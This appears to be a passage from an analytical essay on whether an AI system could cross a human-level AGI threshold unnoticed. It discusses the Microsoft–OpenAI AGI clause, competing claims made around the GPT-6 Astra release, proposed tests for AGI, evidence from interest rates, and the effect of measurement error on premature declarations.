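The 18% chance of a clean pass also assumes that errors are independent across the ten tests. If the same 100 people take every test and happen to be unusually able, the system will look worse in every faculty at once. Correlated errors make a clean pass more likely, and if the correlation were perfect, the chance would be 84%.

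### Who has to decide, and who finds out

For several years, Microsoft and OpenAI had a contractual reason to decide whether AGI had arrived. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, and their agreement came to include a clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the clause's meaning changed. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but a 2023 agreement reportedly defined it by whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. A system could match people on every cognitive test without earning that much, or earn it by doing a few things extremely well.

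In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The companies' revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI, which gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare it early. The panel was a check on premature declarations, but it did not protect against AGI being reached unnoticed, because it had nothing to verify until OpenAI made a declaration.

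The clause ended on 27 April 2026, when Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, no panel had to decide whether it was AGI.

Even when a developer has tested a system, outsiders may not see the results. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that OpenAI's launch materials left out GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable work. The omission was odd because OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of such work. The missing score could have been disappointing or impressive. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence on how much AI was speeding up its research, so its staff and METR knew more about that threshold than the public did.

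### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Gizmodo reports that he predicted people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Siegler responded that AGI had become a marketing term.

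On 6 September, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on Nvidia's chips. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) counts at least two earlier occasions when Huang said the same. In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman had offered him an unusual definition of AGI, which was whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Huang said AI had already achieved AGI. His September post didn't mention any definition.

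Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI claims, responded within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the same day.

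ARC Prize had the best evidence for comparing Astra with people, and it declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra had learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the test's human baseline, which is part of what this definition requires. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

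A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared the public evidence on Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. These tests range from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, to the Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The society found that none of them was generally accepted. For Turing's game, it had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models.

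One of these tests is a list of ten tasks by Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They regard success on at least eight as strong evidence of general intelligence. The list includes mastering a new video game within hours, which many people can do, and writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, which very few can. Forrester complains that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, and that Marcus had earlier helped to write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. The complaint about the tasks is fair if the threshold is human level, because a system could fail the hardest ones and still match a well-educated adult.

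The public evidence was too thin to show whether Astra had crossed a human-level threshold. Nobody had published a comparison of its memory or attention with those of a representative sample of adults, and the people arguing about the question used different definitions of "human-level".

### Earlier claims that AGI had arrived

People had declared the arrival of AGI well before Astra. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* describes a 2023 essay in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued that language models were already AGI because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas separates generality from skill, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but poor at most things. He thinks language is the key to generality because predicting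 text requires knowledge about the world, and a model that has mastered language can attempt almost any task put into words.

On this view, most people failed to notice for years that AGI had arrived. But the view's threshold for AGI differs from the human-level one. GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, scored only 27% on the measure by Hendrycks and colleagues, so it could be general without matching people's abilities. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, rejects even the claim of generality. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do after reading far less.

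In early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks went further in a comment in *Nature*, concluding that leading models had reached the first two of three levels of evidence. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three levels: adequate conversation, as in Turing's test; expert performance, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues also concluded that requiring the third level would exclude nearly everyone. In one 2025 Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the real people as human.

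They also argue that general intelligence doesn't require every human ability. Stephen Hawking could barely move, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Marcus replies in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on individual tasks is not general intelligence, and that the comment departs from the historical meaning of AGI.

The two sides disagree about which gaps matter. Chen and colleagues are right that a test of human-level ability should not demand perfection. But a model that wins medals and solves PhD-level problems may still lack abilities that nearly everyone has, such as remembering what they learned yesterday. A gap in memory affects far more mental work than an inability to move, so Hawking's case does not settle whether a system with such a gap has reached human level.

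### Whether a crossing would show in the economy

Some economists think the effects of AGI would be visible without any test. Basil Halperin of the University of Virginia told Roytburg to look at real interest rates, or interest rates after inflation. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. By Halperin's rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about a point to real rates. If investors believed the heads of AI companies, who forecast growth of 5% to 10% or more, real rates would be near 10%.

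They were nowhere near that in September. Real rates had risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra's release added little. Halperin also cited work by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi of MIT, who found that yields on long-term American government bonds fell by an average of more than a tenth of a point around major model releases and stayed lower for weeks. If anything, this suggests the models disappointed investors. Share prices are harder to interpret. On the first day of trading after Huang's post, Nvidia fell 2% while CoreWeave, which rents out computing power to OpenAI, rose 15%.

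This is good evidence that investors did not expect a transformed economy, but weaker evidence that no system had reached human level on cognitive tests. A system can match people and still cost too much to replace them. Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3, for example, cost far more per game than a human tester did. Investors also rely largely on public information, so they can hardly react to a model its developer has kept private.

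The objection is stronger for a product in wide use. If a cheap, popular model could do most office work unaided, employers would soon find out. Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move some old playlists from iTunes to Spotify and had to supervise it for three hours. None of the models Epoch AI tested in November met its standard for employees on any task. A crossing is therefore more likely to go unnoticed for long if the model is private, expensive, or run in a poor harness.

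### Whether there is a line to cross

Ben Goertzel, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". Nothing special has to happen to a system when it passes the ability of a typical adult. A reader of *AGI is Here* made a similar point by citing the philosopher Toby Ord, who compares the approach of AGI to walking up a mountain into cloud. The mist thickens until the walkers can see very little, but they can't say at which step they entered the cloud. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a moment when everyone would agree that AGI had arrived, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all".

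The argument that a human-level threshold could be crossed unnoticed works for a clearly stated threshold, but not for AGI as a loose idea. A stated threshold can be arbitrary and still definite, like the voting age. If a law specifies the tests, the people the system is compared with and the rule for passing, a system either meets the threshold or doesn't, and people can be wrong about which. Without those details, people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may agree on every fact about the system and disagree only about what "AGI" means.

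Some of an AI system's most important effects, including dangerous ones, could also come before it crosses the human-level threshold. Because models are so uneven, a system that reaches the human median in its weakest faculty will probably already be far above it in others.

Another objection, that an ability nobody can draw out is not really an ability, is partly right, because an ability that no feasible procedure could reveal would not count towards the threshold. But a procedure can be feasible before anyone has tried it. "Let's think step by step" was easy to add to a prompt, and the models that benefited from it could have done so before researchers reported the effect. If success depends on a new invention, such as a better kind of memory, it makes more sense to date the crossing from the invention.

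### Declarations that come too early

Measurement error can also make a system appear to have crossed the threshold when it hasn't. Suppose a system is far above the human median in nine faculties but 5 points below it in the tenth, and the standard error is again 5 points. It will appear to pass all ten about 16% of the time. If ten companies each test such a system with a separate group of people, there is an 82% chance that at least one system will appear to have crossed. A company that got this result would have good reason to announce it, while the others might say nothing.

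Requiring a second, independent pass would reduce the chance of a false alarm for one such system from 16% to 2.5%. But it would also reduce the chance of recognising the system that is truly 5 points above the median in everything, from 18% to 3%. Comparing each system with 400 people instead of 100 would lower the false alarm rate of a single test to about 2% and raise the chance of recognising the real crossing to 79%.
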